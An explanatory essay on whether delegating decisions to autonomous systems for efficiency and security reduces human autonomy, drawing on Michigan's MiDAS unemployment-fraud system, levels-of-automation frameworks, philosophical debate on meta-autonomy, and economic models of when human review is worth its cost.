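# Delegating decisions to autonomous systems for security and efficiency, and what it does to human autonomy

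## Two meanings of autonomy and the ways a person can supervise a machine

Delegating to an autonomous system means handing a decision, or a class of decisions, to software or a machine that carries it out without direct human control. Banks delegate lending decisions, employers delegate the screening of job applications, and governments delegate decisions about who is eligible for a benefit. They usually do it because the machine is faster or cheaper than a clerk, or because they expect it to catch errors and fraud that a clerk would miss. A long-standing worry is that people lose the power to decide matters for themselves when they delegate. Engineers and philosophers have both written about this, but they use "autonomy" to mean different things.

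The state of Michigan made such a delegation from October 2013 to August 2015. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, relied on a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to find claimants who had obtained money by fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, filed in December 2020, describes the process. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage reports and flagged those that did not match. It then generated a questionnaire for the claimant, ran the answers through "logic trees" (chains of if-then rules), issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the debt, if necessary out of tax refunds and wages. A claimant who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did a claimant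 who denied any intent to deceive but ticked "I needed the money" further down the same form. The penalty was two or four times the overpayment, depending on its size, plus interest of one percent a month.

The motives were partly efficiency and partly security. The system's stated purpose was to make fraud findings quicker and better. Rachael Kohl, a law professor who specialises in unemployment insurance, traces the system to a fear of fraud common to every state's benefit programme. One contractor, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". The staff thought such findings too punitive, and the contractor saw their judgement as a problem that automation would fix.

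Claimants sued, and the state reviewed its fraud findings. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final count for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had resolved on its own, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the investigators. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

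Three roles are mixed together in a story like this one. The delegator is the person or body that hands the decision over, here the agency, on the advice of its contractors. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch, approve or override what the system does, here an examiner on the agency's staff, in those cases that reached an examiner at all. The decision subject is the person whom the decision is about. Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave her name to the federal lawsuit, was one: the agency billed her for $7,095 in overpaid benefits and added a penalty of $28,380. (She said she had been unaware of the questionnaire, though somebody had checked her online account 22 times between its posting and the finding.)

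One person can hold all three roles, like a driver who lets a navigation program pick the route home. The philosopher Carina Prunkl gives an example without a machine in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*. Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to buy her groceries and lets him choose them. She has freely delegated a decision about her own dinner, and hardly anyone would say that she has given up her autonomy. Michigan's claimants, by contrast, did not agree to delegate the decisions about them. Prunkl observes that people who say "humans" should choose which decisions to delegate often don't specify whether they mean users, operators or citizens, and that the demands on designers and governments differ radically depending on which group is meant.

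When different people hold the roles, it is also harder to determine who is responsible for a mistake. The federal suit named contractors and agency officials. Sutton (2023), writing for the federal appeals court, ruled for two of the agency's supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

### Human autonomy and system autonomy

Human autonomy is a person's capacity to act on their own beliefs, values and reasons, with real options to choose from. Prunkl divides it into two requirements, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that the person's beliefs and values are truly their own and not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency means that the person can carry out their decisions and take charge of the important parts of their life, which requires certain freedoms and options worth having.

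A system can damage one kind of autonomy without damaging the other. MiDAS damaged claimants' agency by taking their money, and with it much of what they could do next, but it didn't change what they believed or valued. Prunkl gives the opposite example of a social media feed that manipulates users into staying on the platform longer than they would approve of on reflection. These users keep their options but lose some control over their own motives. Systems can also support either kind of autonomy, for instance by helping a doctor notice a bias in a diagnosis.

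System autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without direct human control or supervision. Technical writers sometimes also require that the machine learn from experience. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, Simon Chesterman (2019) distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. Cruise control is automated because it holds the speed while the driver remains in charge, whereas a car that makes driving decisions without the driver's input is autonomous. Chesterman would not normally call software autonomous if it only applies rules that people wrote, so on that view MiDAS was automated. The distinction made little difference to the claimants, because a crude chain of if-then rules could issue a fraud finding overnight with nobody watching, and that is enough to meet the broad definition of system autonomy.

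Human autonomy and machine autonomy are different kinds of thing. A person's autonomy rests on forming beliefs and values, and many political and moral institutions take it as a foundation. A machine's autonomy has no worth beyond its usefulness for a given task. A burglar alarm, for example, has a fair amount of system autonomy but none of what Prunkl means by human autonomy. Using the same word for both is misleading because it suggests a single quantity divided between people and machines, so that any gain for a machine is a loss for someone. Some engineers have even written of a "transfer" of autonomy from people to machines. Whether increasing machine autonomy tends to reduce human autonomy is disputed, and Prunkl's answer is that there is no inherent trade-off.

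### In, on and out of the loop

People who design or regulate such systems often describe supervision by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts. The system in the Michigan case can run with a person in any of these positions.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With MiDAS, this means the software flags a case and collects the questionnaire, but no notice goes out until an examiner has read the file and found fraud. Staff handled some cases this way, but according to the court, they used the same logic trees as the computer, so an examiner who followed them faithfully would have found fraud wherever the software did.

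With a human on the loop (Chesterman writes "over the loop"), the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. MiDAS, as the court described it, had no such mode. If it had, the computer might have made its findings overnight and held the notices for, say, five working days, during which an examiner could review the list and strike out doubtful findings. Any finding the examiner did not strike out would then have taken effect.

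When a human is out of the loop, no one can review or override the system's actions in time. Much of the Michigan caseload ran this way, with the finding, notice and demand for payment following one another automatically, though the exact share is uncertain. The agency's 2017 review attributed 64 percent of the unappealed findings to the computer, while the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8 percent of all findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated". The two counts most likely use different definitions, since the parties to the lawsuit used that term inconsistently. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but an appeal is a poor substitute for an overseer because it depends on the claimant knowing about the decision, and many learned of it after the deadline.

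Upstart, for example, is an American company whose software assesses borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. It reported that 91 percent of the loans it enabled in the third quarter of 2025 were fully automated, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. "Fully automated" means that nobody at Upstart intervened. The lenders are the delegators, and the applicants are the decision subjects.

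The words "in time" matter in these definitions. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to intervene, so a human was nominally on the loop, but in the last seconds the human was effectively out of it. As Chesterman recounts, the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled that function, and the system had no way to alert the driver, who had probably been watching a video. The driver braked about a second after the collision.

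### Levels of automation

Three positions are too few for engineers who must decide exactly what a machine will do. The best-known finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Deep work was dangerous for divers, and the machines of the time could not be trusted to work alone, so an operator on the surface had to share the job with an onboard computer. The scale has ten levels, which later writers have reworded slightly. The standard version is as follows.

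| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Can stop the action |
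| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program selects the event for reporting | May never learn of the action |
| 10 | Selects and acts without reference to the person | Nothing |

At level 5 the human is in the loop, and at level 6 the human is on the loop. From level 7 up, the human is out of the loop, unless the action is slow or reversible enough for someone who learns of it later to undo it. The overnight runs of MiDAS were at about level 8. Staff had to open a case file to see the word "batch", which meant that the computer had moved the case along. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output. Systems at levels 9 and 10 could hardly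 meet this requirement.

A single ladder is limited because it gives one number to a system that does several different things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can set each function at its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper argues that this choice matters because automation changes the work people do and does not only reduce it. More recent schemes also assign levels of autonomy to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

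The level of automation can vary between functions within a single case. In a Michigan case that went to an examiner, the computer gathered and analysed the wage data, and issued the notice once the examiner had made a finding. Three of the four functions were highly automated, but a person made the decision. Cahoo's case, by contrast, began with a person. Her former employer protested that she had quit, and an examiner reviewed the file and opened the fraud case manually. The questionnaire went out automatically, and a year later the rule that silence means fraud determined the outcome.

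The separation also explains why having a person at the point of decision helped less than one might hope. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and where they gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS divided the total evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job and draws benefits for the other nine. The formula assigns $400 to every week, so the benefits for the nine weeks without work look like fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes to this averaging 72 percent of the 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had taken some part. The error entered during analysis, before any examiner made a decision, and an examiner who trusted the figures would have passed it on.

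### The argument for a trade-off

With these terms in place, the argument that security and efficiency come at the expense of human autonomy can be set out in steps.

1. For a growing range of decisions, machines are faster, cheaper or safer than people, so efficiency and security favour delegation.
2. Delegation removes those decisions from people.
3. Human oversight is meant to make up for the loss, by keeping a person in a position to correct or stop the machine.
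4. Oversight may fail, because the overseer lacks the time, the information, the attention or the authority to change the outcome.

The conclusion is that delegating decisions to autonomous systems for efficiency and security will reduce human autonomy, even where a person is formally in charge.

Each step needs evidence, and step 1 is weaker than it looks. A system that produces findings quickly is efficient only if the findings are good enough to keep. By August 2017 Michigan was refunding more than $20.8 million, after people had to review tens of thousands of cases. This was one badly designed system, so it is little evidence of how a well-designed one would perform.

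Step 2 leaves unclear whose decisions were delegated. In Michigan, the examiners lost decisions they used to make. The claimants had never decided their own cases, so delegation could not take that power from them. They lost the chance to explain themselves to someone who could judge whether they had meant to deceive, and many of them then lost the money. If the argument is about decision subjects, it needs a further premise, that people are less able to direct their own lives when a machine rather than an official decides about them. That may be true of some decisions but not others, since a claimant might well prefer a careful program to a careless or hostile clerk.

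Governments commonly take step 3 after something has gone wrong. Michigan stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. A news report from early 2017 in the AI Incident Database describes a new state law that forbids the agency to find fraud without human verification. Chesterman doubts that a general rule of this kind would achieve much, and expects routine human approval of computer-prompted outcomes to be ineffective in practice. If that is right, the Michigan law could change few findings even though a person approves each one.

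## Does more machine autonomy mean less human autonomy?

In 2017 and 2018, researchers, companies and public bodies published many sets of ethical principles for AI. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent sets, four of which explicitly included human autonomy. They argue that people who adopt AI willingly cede some of their decision-making power to it, and that the growth of artificial autonomy may then undermine human autonomy.

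They propose meta-autonomy as a remedy, which they also call a "decide-to-delegate" model. People choose which decisions to make themselves and which to hand over, and they can take any decision back. Designers should therefore restrict the autonomy of machines and make it reversible. Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and regain full control of the plane.

Floridi and Cowls allow people to cede a decision when overriding reasons, such as efficacy, outweigh the loss of control, so an airline may use an autopilot simply because it holds a course well. They also ask that people choose with some knowledge of how the AI would act in their place. But they do not say how much efficacy is enough or who should do the weighing, and a delegator who gains from the efficacy may weigh it differently from someone who loses control without that gain.

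The idea appeared a little before its name, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Under the sixteenth principle, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, and the systems should serve goals that people have set. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, illustrates the principle with a journey. Most people let a map program choose the route, and many look forward to a car that drives itself. Letting the car choose the destination is different, because the passenger would then be delegating the objective and not just the means.

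The Montréal Declaration changed its emphasis between versions. The November 2017 draft, quoted in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), called for AI development to promote the autonomy of human beings and control the autonomy of computer systems. The final text, which supporters signed in December 2018 (*The Montreal Declaration*, The Conversation), aims to increase individuals' control over their lives and environment. These aims can conflict, since a person may gain control over their life by controlling a machine less closely.

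The fullest of these early versions is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group calls "autonomous" something of a misnomer for a machine, because autonomy originally meant a person's capacity to set their own norms and laws. (Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, from May 2026, still describes one form of autonomy as belonging to the machine.) The group wants such systems to honour people's ability to choose "whether, when and how" to delegate. It also wants them to be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not intervene or shut them down.

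### Prunkl's reply

Prunkl quotes the warning about artificial autonomy and asks whether the trade-off is inherent, meaning that it arises merely because a system operates without human control. To answer, Prunkl considers the two parts of human autonomy separately, first authenticity and then agency.

The question is easier to answer for authenticity. A system's effect on a person's authenticity depends on its design and on how and in what context people use it, not on how independently it runs. For example, two systems may run with equally little supervision, yet one may feed a person manipulative content while the other may help the same person think through a hard decision.

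Prunkl's argument about agency rests on the example of Sarah, who asks John to buy her groceries. Nobody forces her to ask him or to eat what he brings. Prunkl concludes that delegation leaves autonomy intact as long as it is voluntary and based on informed consent. One could add that Sarah's autonomy doesn't depend on how much freedom John has in the shop. A detailed list would give him less freedom but would hardly make her more autonomous, and writing it would take up time she was trying to save.

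One objection is that Sarah may come to need John. Prunkl answers that people already depend on fire, electricity and one another, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. The relevant question is whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. Prunkl accepts that autonomous systems can do harm. Automated loan decisions, for example, can close off important choices for applicants, and the risks may grow as such systems spread. But the paper attributes the harm to how people use a system, the context, and the unpredictability of some systems, rather than to their acting independently.

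The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. A year before the warning that Prunkl quotes, Floridi and colleagues wrote that the relationship between people's agency and the agency they delegate is "not zero-sum". The remaining disagreement is that Floridi and Cowls want limits on machine autonomy as such, whereas Prunkl would examine how a particular system affects particular freedoms.

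The reply is also limited because Sarah's case refutes only the claim that delegation always reduces autonomy. The argument for a trade-off depends on the weaker claim that delegating for efficiency and security tends to reduce autonomy in the conditions under which people actually delegate. Sarah's arrangement with a friend is not much evidence about those conditions.

A system's independence is also hard to separate from its design, because designers and operators choose whether it may act without approval. If we count every harm from missing supervision as a harm from design, no evidence could show that independence was to blame. A fairer test would keep the rules the same and change only how independently the system applies them. Michigan came close to this test because its examiners used the same logic trees as the computer. Reviewers later reversed a far larger share of the fraud findings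 that the computer had made alone than of those that had also gone to an investigator. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But if the investigators account for even part of the gap, then the bad rules harmed people with or without an investigator, and the system's independence made the harm worse.

### When the choice to delegate is not free

Prunkl raises a case where Sarah has no time to shop and no choice but to ask John. Prunkl then turns to dependence and its legitimacy without settling whether Sarah chose freely.

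Koralus (2025) explains in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* why this case may become common. As life grows more complicated, people who refuse AI help risk becoming ineffective, particularly in competition with others who accept it. But if they accept it, they risk letting the software's suggestions set their priorities, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". For example, a translator whose rivals all use machine translation is free to refuse it, but may not be able to live on the work that remains. It would be misleading to call the translator's decision voluntary, even though nobody has coerced them.

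Asking people whether they are content with a delegation does not always show whether it has reduced their autonomy. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, describe an employee whose boss never offers a promotion, and who comes to think the management jobs weren't attractive anyway. The preference is sincere, but it formed because the opportunity was missing. A worker who has no alternative to an automated scheduling system might come to like it in the same way.

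On the other hand, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, quote the philosopher John Danaher's observation that no law or moral duty compels people to use AI assistants. People can usually decide whether to adopt one and whether to keep using it, and treating them as helpless itself fails to respect their autonomy. This seems right for a music recommender, but less so for software that an employer requires.

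Who starts the delegation also appears to matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, cites research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they initiated the delegation, and sometimes resisted when the system did. However, this finding concerns perceived control, and people can feel in control of a choice that software has largely made for them.

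### Handing over a decision to avoid the blame

Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, suggests that many people who delegate decisions would rather give up control than keep it. "Autonomy" combines the Greek words for "self" and "law", while "automation" comes from a verb meaning to act offhand or by chance. Philosophers from Kant onwards reserved "autonomy" for people. Chiodo sees a double reversal, in which people call vehicles and weapons autonomous while behaving more like automata themselves, passing on whatever a system has decided. Chiodo's explanation is that autonomy brings responsibility, and people who let a machine decide can blame it when something goes wrong.

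Two of Chiodo's experiences support the claim. Google once displayed the wrong university for Chiodo, and each correction request, even with links to official pages, received the same automatic refusal from a no-reply address. The error had come from an outdated page at a former publisher, where a person understood the problem and fixed it. Chiodo also sat for years on a university committee that used an automated system to assess publications. The system wrongly marked some humanities articles as missing from a major index, and the committee knew that it handled exceptions badly but kept it. The system saved time and, in Chiodo's view, let members blame it for any mistake.

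Two anecdotes cannot show how common this motive is, and the history of the words is weak evidence about the machines, many of which follow fixed rules rather than chance. The explanation also does not fit every case. Michigan's contractor recommended automation because the staff hesitated to find fraud, which suggests that the staff took their responsibility seriously. Even so, Chiodo identifies a gap in Prunkl's test. The committee members delegated voluntarily and knew the system's faults, so the delegation passes the test for them, but the colleagues whose articles the system misjudged had nobody with whom to dispute the decision.

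### When the decision is about someone else

Sarah's consent matters because she both delegates the shopping and eats the food. When a bank automates its lending, the bank consents, but the applicant is affected by the decision. Prunkl attributes the harm of an unfair refusal to how the bank uses the system. That is consistent, but it means that requiring delegation to be voluntary and informed protects only the delegator.

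Meta-autonomy has the same problem because, as Prunkl remarks, "humans" is ambiguous. Suppose Michigan had promised in 2013 that "humans" would retain the power to decide which decisions to delegate. If the word means the operators, the state kept its promise, because the agency chose to automate its fraud findings and stopped doing so two years later. If it means the claimants, each of them should have been able to ask for a person to decide, and the agency would have needed the staff to do it and notices that people saw. If it means the citizens, the public or its representatives should have debated the system before the agency bought it. The European Group on Ethics favours democratic debate of this kind for key decisions about how to regulate AI, but a claimant on the losing side of the debate would still be subject to the automated system.

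Floridi and Cowls ask whether "we" are the patient receiving the treatment or the doctor prescribing it, and answer that it depends on who "we" are. People have unequal power to delegate, and a small fraction of humanity is developing technologies that transform the lives of almost everyone else. Floridi and Cowls treat this inequality under a separate principle, justice, so a reader who uses meta-autonomy alone as the standard will miss it.

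A single system can affect the overseer and the decision subject in different ways. The Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* gives the example of software that estimates a defendant's risk for a court. Judges may feel pressure to conform to the estimate, which narrows their freedom to decide. Defendants face a judgment based on how other people with similar profiles behaved. Laitinen and Sahlgren answer the defendants' complaint by arguing that generalising from groups is unavoidable and often acceptable, provided that the information captures the morally important facts about the person in enough detail. Judges generalise too, and if this argument is right, the defendant's complaint should be about the quality of the information, while the judge's is about who really makes the decision.

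The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies takes the stricter view that it is wrong to manage and decide about human beings as one manages objects or data, even where the technology allows it. This objection rests on human dignity, so a more accurate system would not remove it. Prunkl's account is about effects on a person's options and values, so it does not directly answer the objection. Someone may object to being judged by a machine even when the judgment is fair and favourable.

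People should at least know when a decision has been delegated to an autonomous system. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, identifies an area of conflict between the autonomy of the application and that of users and affected people. It calls for any delegation of decision-making authority to be explicit and intended, and in general not secret.

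### When nobody can take the decision back

Floridi and Cowls require that a delegation remain overridable "in principle". This is easy with an autopilot, because the pilot is at the controls and knows how to fly. An office that has dismissed its examiners can switch off its software just as quickly, but it has nobody left to do the work.

The self-driving car company Waymo deliberately gave up one kind of reversibility. Chiodo quotes its 2017 safety report, in which the company explains that test drivers trusted the technology too much and did not watch the road well enough to take over when needed. Waymo therefore built cars that do all the driving, "allowing passengers to stay passengers". A passenger cannot take over the driving mid-journey, and so lacks the kind of control a pilot has, but still decides whether to ride and where to go. This preserves the passenger's meta-autonomy at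 the level of the trip, at least while other ways of travelling remain.

Even that level may be hard to keep with systems that many people rely on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes one comment predicting that people will depend on a system so critically that they cannot "just turn it off" and diagnose the problem. This is a forecast, and it takes evidence to establish how far dependence and lost skill prevent people from taking over again. But it exposes a weakness in the comparison with fire and electricity. Dependence on them may be defensible and still be practically irreversible, so whether a dependence is legitimate and whether it can be reversed need to be checked separately.

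Taking back a delegation also does not undo the decisions already made. Michigan stopped its automatic findings in August 2015 but was still refunding claimants two years later. A delegator can therefore keep full meta-autonomy while the people affected by the decisions suffer losses that are hard to reverse.

### When small delegations add up

Even if each delegation passes every test so far, the total may still be worrying. Rubel and colleagues distinguish local autonomy, over particular decisions, from global autonomy, over the general course of one's life. Their character Bari has local autonomy without global autonomy, because she has to care for her relatives, cook for the family and obey her husband, but can largely choose how she does these things. Ali, by contrast, runs most of her life as she pleases but cannot get her employer to change the projects she dislikes.

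Sarah gives up at most a little local autonomy when John does the shopping. Suppose over several years she also lets software manage her diary, answer her letters, invest her savings and pick the jobs she applies for. She agrees to every step and could reverse any of them. She might end up rather like Bari, choosing the details of her life but not its overall shape. Or she might have more time for the things she cares about. Floridi and colleagues mention the washing machine, which freed people, especially women, from much domestic drudgery.

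To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know whether people delegate decisions they consider important, rather than how many they delegate. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that restrictions on religion matter greatly to a person's freedom, while red traffic lights hardly matter, however many there are. Koralus gives a reason to expect that people will delegate important decisions. In a January 2026 speech published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2026), he argues that AI increases productivity more when people use it higher up the chain of judgment. Stating a broad goal often works better than micromanaging, and AI can also help people come up with ideas and find alternatives, until it is unclear whose judgment is at work.

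People do set their own limits on what they delegate. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should carry out, how much it should lead and who should have authority over consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for their own sake. A person could thus delegate a lot of work and keep the decisions that matter. However, these stated preferences do not show that people keep to their limits when exceeding them saves effort. The same accumulation can happen across a whole society, where no single person's choices would stop it.

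### What designers and users owe

If harm comes largely from design and use, as Prunkl argues, then the people who design and use a system need to know what respect for autonomy requires of them. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that respect is a duty, and that present machines cannot have duties because they are not moral agents. They therefore separate norms about what a thing ought to be like from norms about what people ought to do. A clock ought to show the right time, although it has no duty to do so. The clockmaker ought to make clocks that work, and the seller ought to warn customers about an unreliable one. Likewise, an AI system ought not to obstruct human autonomy, and its designers, sellers, users and maintainers, as well as legislators, have a duty to ensure that it does not.

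One way to decide how a system should behave is to ask what a person in its place would owe to those affected. A friend driving you to a restaurant should not take you to a different one because the food is healthier. By this standard, a self-driving car should not either. A friend would also notice that a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes, but a recommender that tracks only clicks would miss this, so designers should let users opt out of recommendations based on their past behavior. When a system restricts what people can do, they have a claim to information about how it works, so that they can decide how to respond.

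Laitinen and Sahlgren also set out when someone may override a person's choice for that person's own good. The interference must address a substantial and preventable harm or loss of benefit, be highly likely to prevent it, bring benefits that outweigh its risks, and restrict the person as little as possible. These conditions are stricter than the decide-to-delegate model's appeal to efficacy alone. Automatic emergency braking would probably meet them, because it acts for a second or two to prevent a crash. A benefit agency's savings on staff would not count, because they do not benefit the person whose choice the system overrides. The agency would have to justify the system in some other way, such as by the protection it gives other people.

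### The conditions for a trade-off

Judging whether machine autonomy trades off against human autonomy requires a baseline. The most informative baseline is the same person under the same rules, with a less independent system or a human official making the decision. A trade-off exists if the more independent system leaves that person with fewer real options, or with less control over their own values and reasons. We should expect a trade-off under five conditions. These can hold for some people and not others, so researchers have to specify whose autonomy they are measuring.

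1. People cannot refuse the delegation at a cost they can bear. Researchers can look at what happens to those who do refuse, including whether they wait longer, pay more or lose work. If refusers do about as well as everyone else, the condition fails.
2. Decision subjects did not agree to the delegation and cannot get a person with authority to reconsider the result. Appeal records bear on this if they show how many people knew of the decision in time, and how often appeals succeeded before and after automation.
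3. The delegator cannot take the decision back soon enough to matter. Outages and drills, in which staff have to work without the system, test this directly.
4. The delegations together reach a person's aims as well as the means to them. Testing this would require following the same people for years, recording which important decisions they still make and what they do with the time they save.
5. The system changes what people want in ways that they would reject on reflection. Experimenters can tell users how the system steered them and ask whether they still endorse the choice. A "no" is strong evidence of a trade-off, while a "yes" is weaker evidence against one, because people also adapt their preferences to whatever is on offer.

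## The efficiency argument for handing decisions over

Organisations delegated decisions long before computers, because their leaders have too little time to make every decision well. Delegating saves them time and gives the decision to someone who knows more about it but may want something different. Economists have modelled this exchange of control for information, and their models also help explain delegation to machines.

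### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one without knowing more. Each can make an effort to find out. If the boss learns the values, the boss chooses and has both kinds of authority. If only the subordinate learns them, the subordinate recommends a personal favourite and the boss accepts it.

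The boss could overrule the recommendation, but an uninformed boss would probably replace it with something worse. In this model, rubber-stamping is therefore sensible if the boss and the person making the recommendation want similar enough things. An examiner who has eight hours to approve 200 computer-generated findings is in much the same position. The examiner can refuse any finding but has less than two and a half minutes to learn why it might be wrong, so real authority goes to whoever wrote the program's rules, even though the examiner keeps formal authority.

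Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. They find that a well-run organisation always operates with some overload. When a boss is too busy to interfere, subordinates have more reason to investigate projects properly, since their work is more likely to count. This benefit mostly disappears when the subordinate is software, which doesn't need to be motivated. A company that overloads the people who review its software saves on wages but loses control, without getting more initiative in return.

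### How a better machine can lead to less human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an employer who can give the final decision either to a worker or to an AI. The AI identifies the employer's best option with probability q. The worker learns what the options are worth with probability h, which depends on effort, and then favours an option worth only a fraction a of the best one to the employer. Whichever of them does not have the final decision acts as a backup. If the best option is worth B, the employer can expect:

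- B × [q + (1 − q) × h × a] if the AI decides;
- B × [h × a + (1 − h) × q] if the worker decides.

If the worker's effort stayed the same, the employer would do at least as well by letting the AI decide, because the AI chooses what the employer wants. But a worker whose findings will often go unused has less reason to look for them, and may stop paying attention. Effort also falls when the worker keeps the final decision, since the worker can rely on a good AI as a backup, but it falls less.

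The table shows an example in which the employer values its best option at 100 and the worker's favourite at 80. The worker values the employer's best option half as much as their own favourite, and would investigate fully if there were no AI. The worker's effort is then 1 − q if the AI decides and 1 − q/2 if the worker decides.

| How often the AI finds the best option | Worker's effort if the AI decides | Employer's result | Worker's effort if the worker decides | Employer's result |
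|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 40% | 60% | 68.8 | 80% | 72 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 | 62.5% | 78.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 90.8 | 55% | 84.5 |

A mediocre AI leaves the employer worse off than no AI, and the loss is smaller if the worker keeps the final decision. A very good AI should make the decision. When the AI's quality is between these two levels, Athey and colleagues find that an employer may rationally limit its performance to keep the worker alert. They call the result "unreliable AI" when the AI decides. When the worker decides, the employer may even choose "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations the worker dislikes enough to want to avoid.

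Some evidence supports the effect on effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on human judgement and AI, cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters received AI evaluations of job applicants. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI read the résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. However, the workers in the model care only about the outcome and their own effort. A nurse or a judge may check carefully out of duty, in which case effort would fall more slowly than in the table. The model also leaves out other people affected by the decision, such as the job applicants.

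### When a human review is worth its cost

Suppose a machine makes the decisions and a person reviews each one. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, L the loss from each error, r the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. The review saves e × r × L per decision on average, so it pays only if

e × r × L > c.

If the machine is wrong 2 percent of the time and each error costs $500, errors cost an average of $10 per decision. A reviewer who catches half of them saves $5 per decision, so a review that costs $2 is worth paying for. The same review breaks even if the reviewer catches 20 percent of the errors, and loses money below that rate. An employer has to measure the catch rate because people often miss more of a machine's errors than its designers expect.

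The rule becomes harder to satisfy as machines improve. At an error rate of 0.4 percent, even a perfect reviewer saves only $2, which just covers the cost of the review. Below that rate, no reviewer is worth paying for unless errors become more expensive as they become rarer. In Athey and colleagues' model, r may also fall as the machine improves, because the reviewer expects to find nothing.

The formula also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose the reviewer who catches half the errors also overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions, and each of these mistakes also costs $500. They would add an average of $4.90 per decision, which cancels nearly all of the $5 saved.

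The result depends heavily on whose losses count towards L. An agency that wrongly fines a claimant $500 may lose only $20 itself, for handling the complaint. If it counts only its own losses, a reviewer who catches half the errors saves it 20 cents per decision, and it will conclude that review is a waste of money. If it counted the claimant's loss too, it would conclude the opposite. The efficiency argument is sound only if it counts everyone's losses, which delegators do not always have a reason to do.

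Even with every cost included, the rule gives no weight to deciding for oneself. It treats a person as an error detector, to be kept or removed according to how many errors they detect. We can add a value v for having a person make the decision, so that review is worthwhile if

e × r × L + v > c.

In the example with the 10 percent catch rate, review is now worthwhile if v exceeds $1. An agency that makes a million decisions a year would pay a net $1 million a year for review, which may be reasonable, but someone has to be willing to pay it.

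This value arises only when a person really decides. If an overseer properly considers one file in ten and approves the rest unread, each considered file must be worth more than $10 to give the same result. Formal authority without real authority produces almost none of v but costs nearly as much as real authority.

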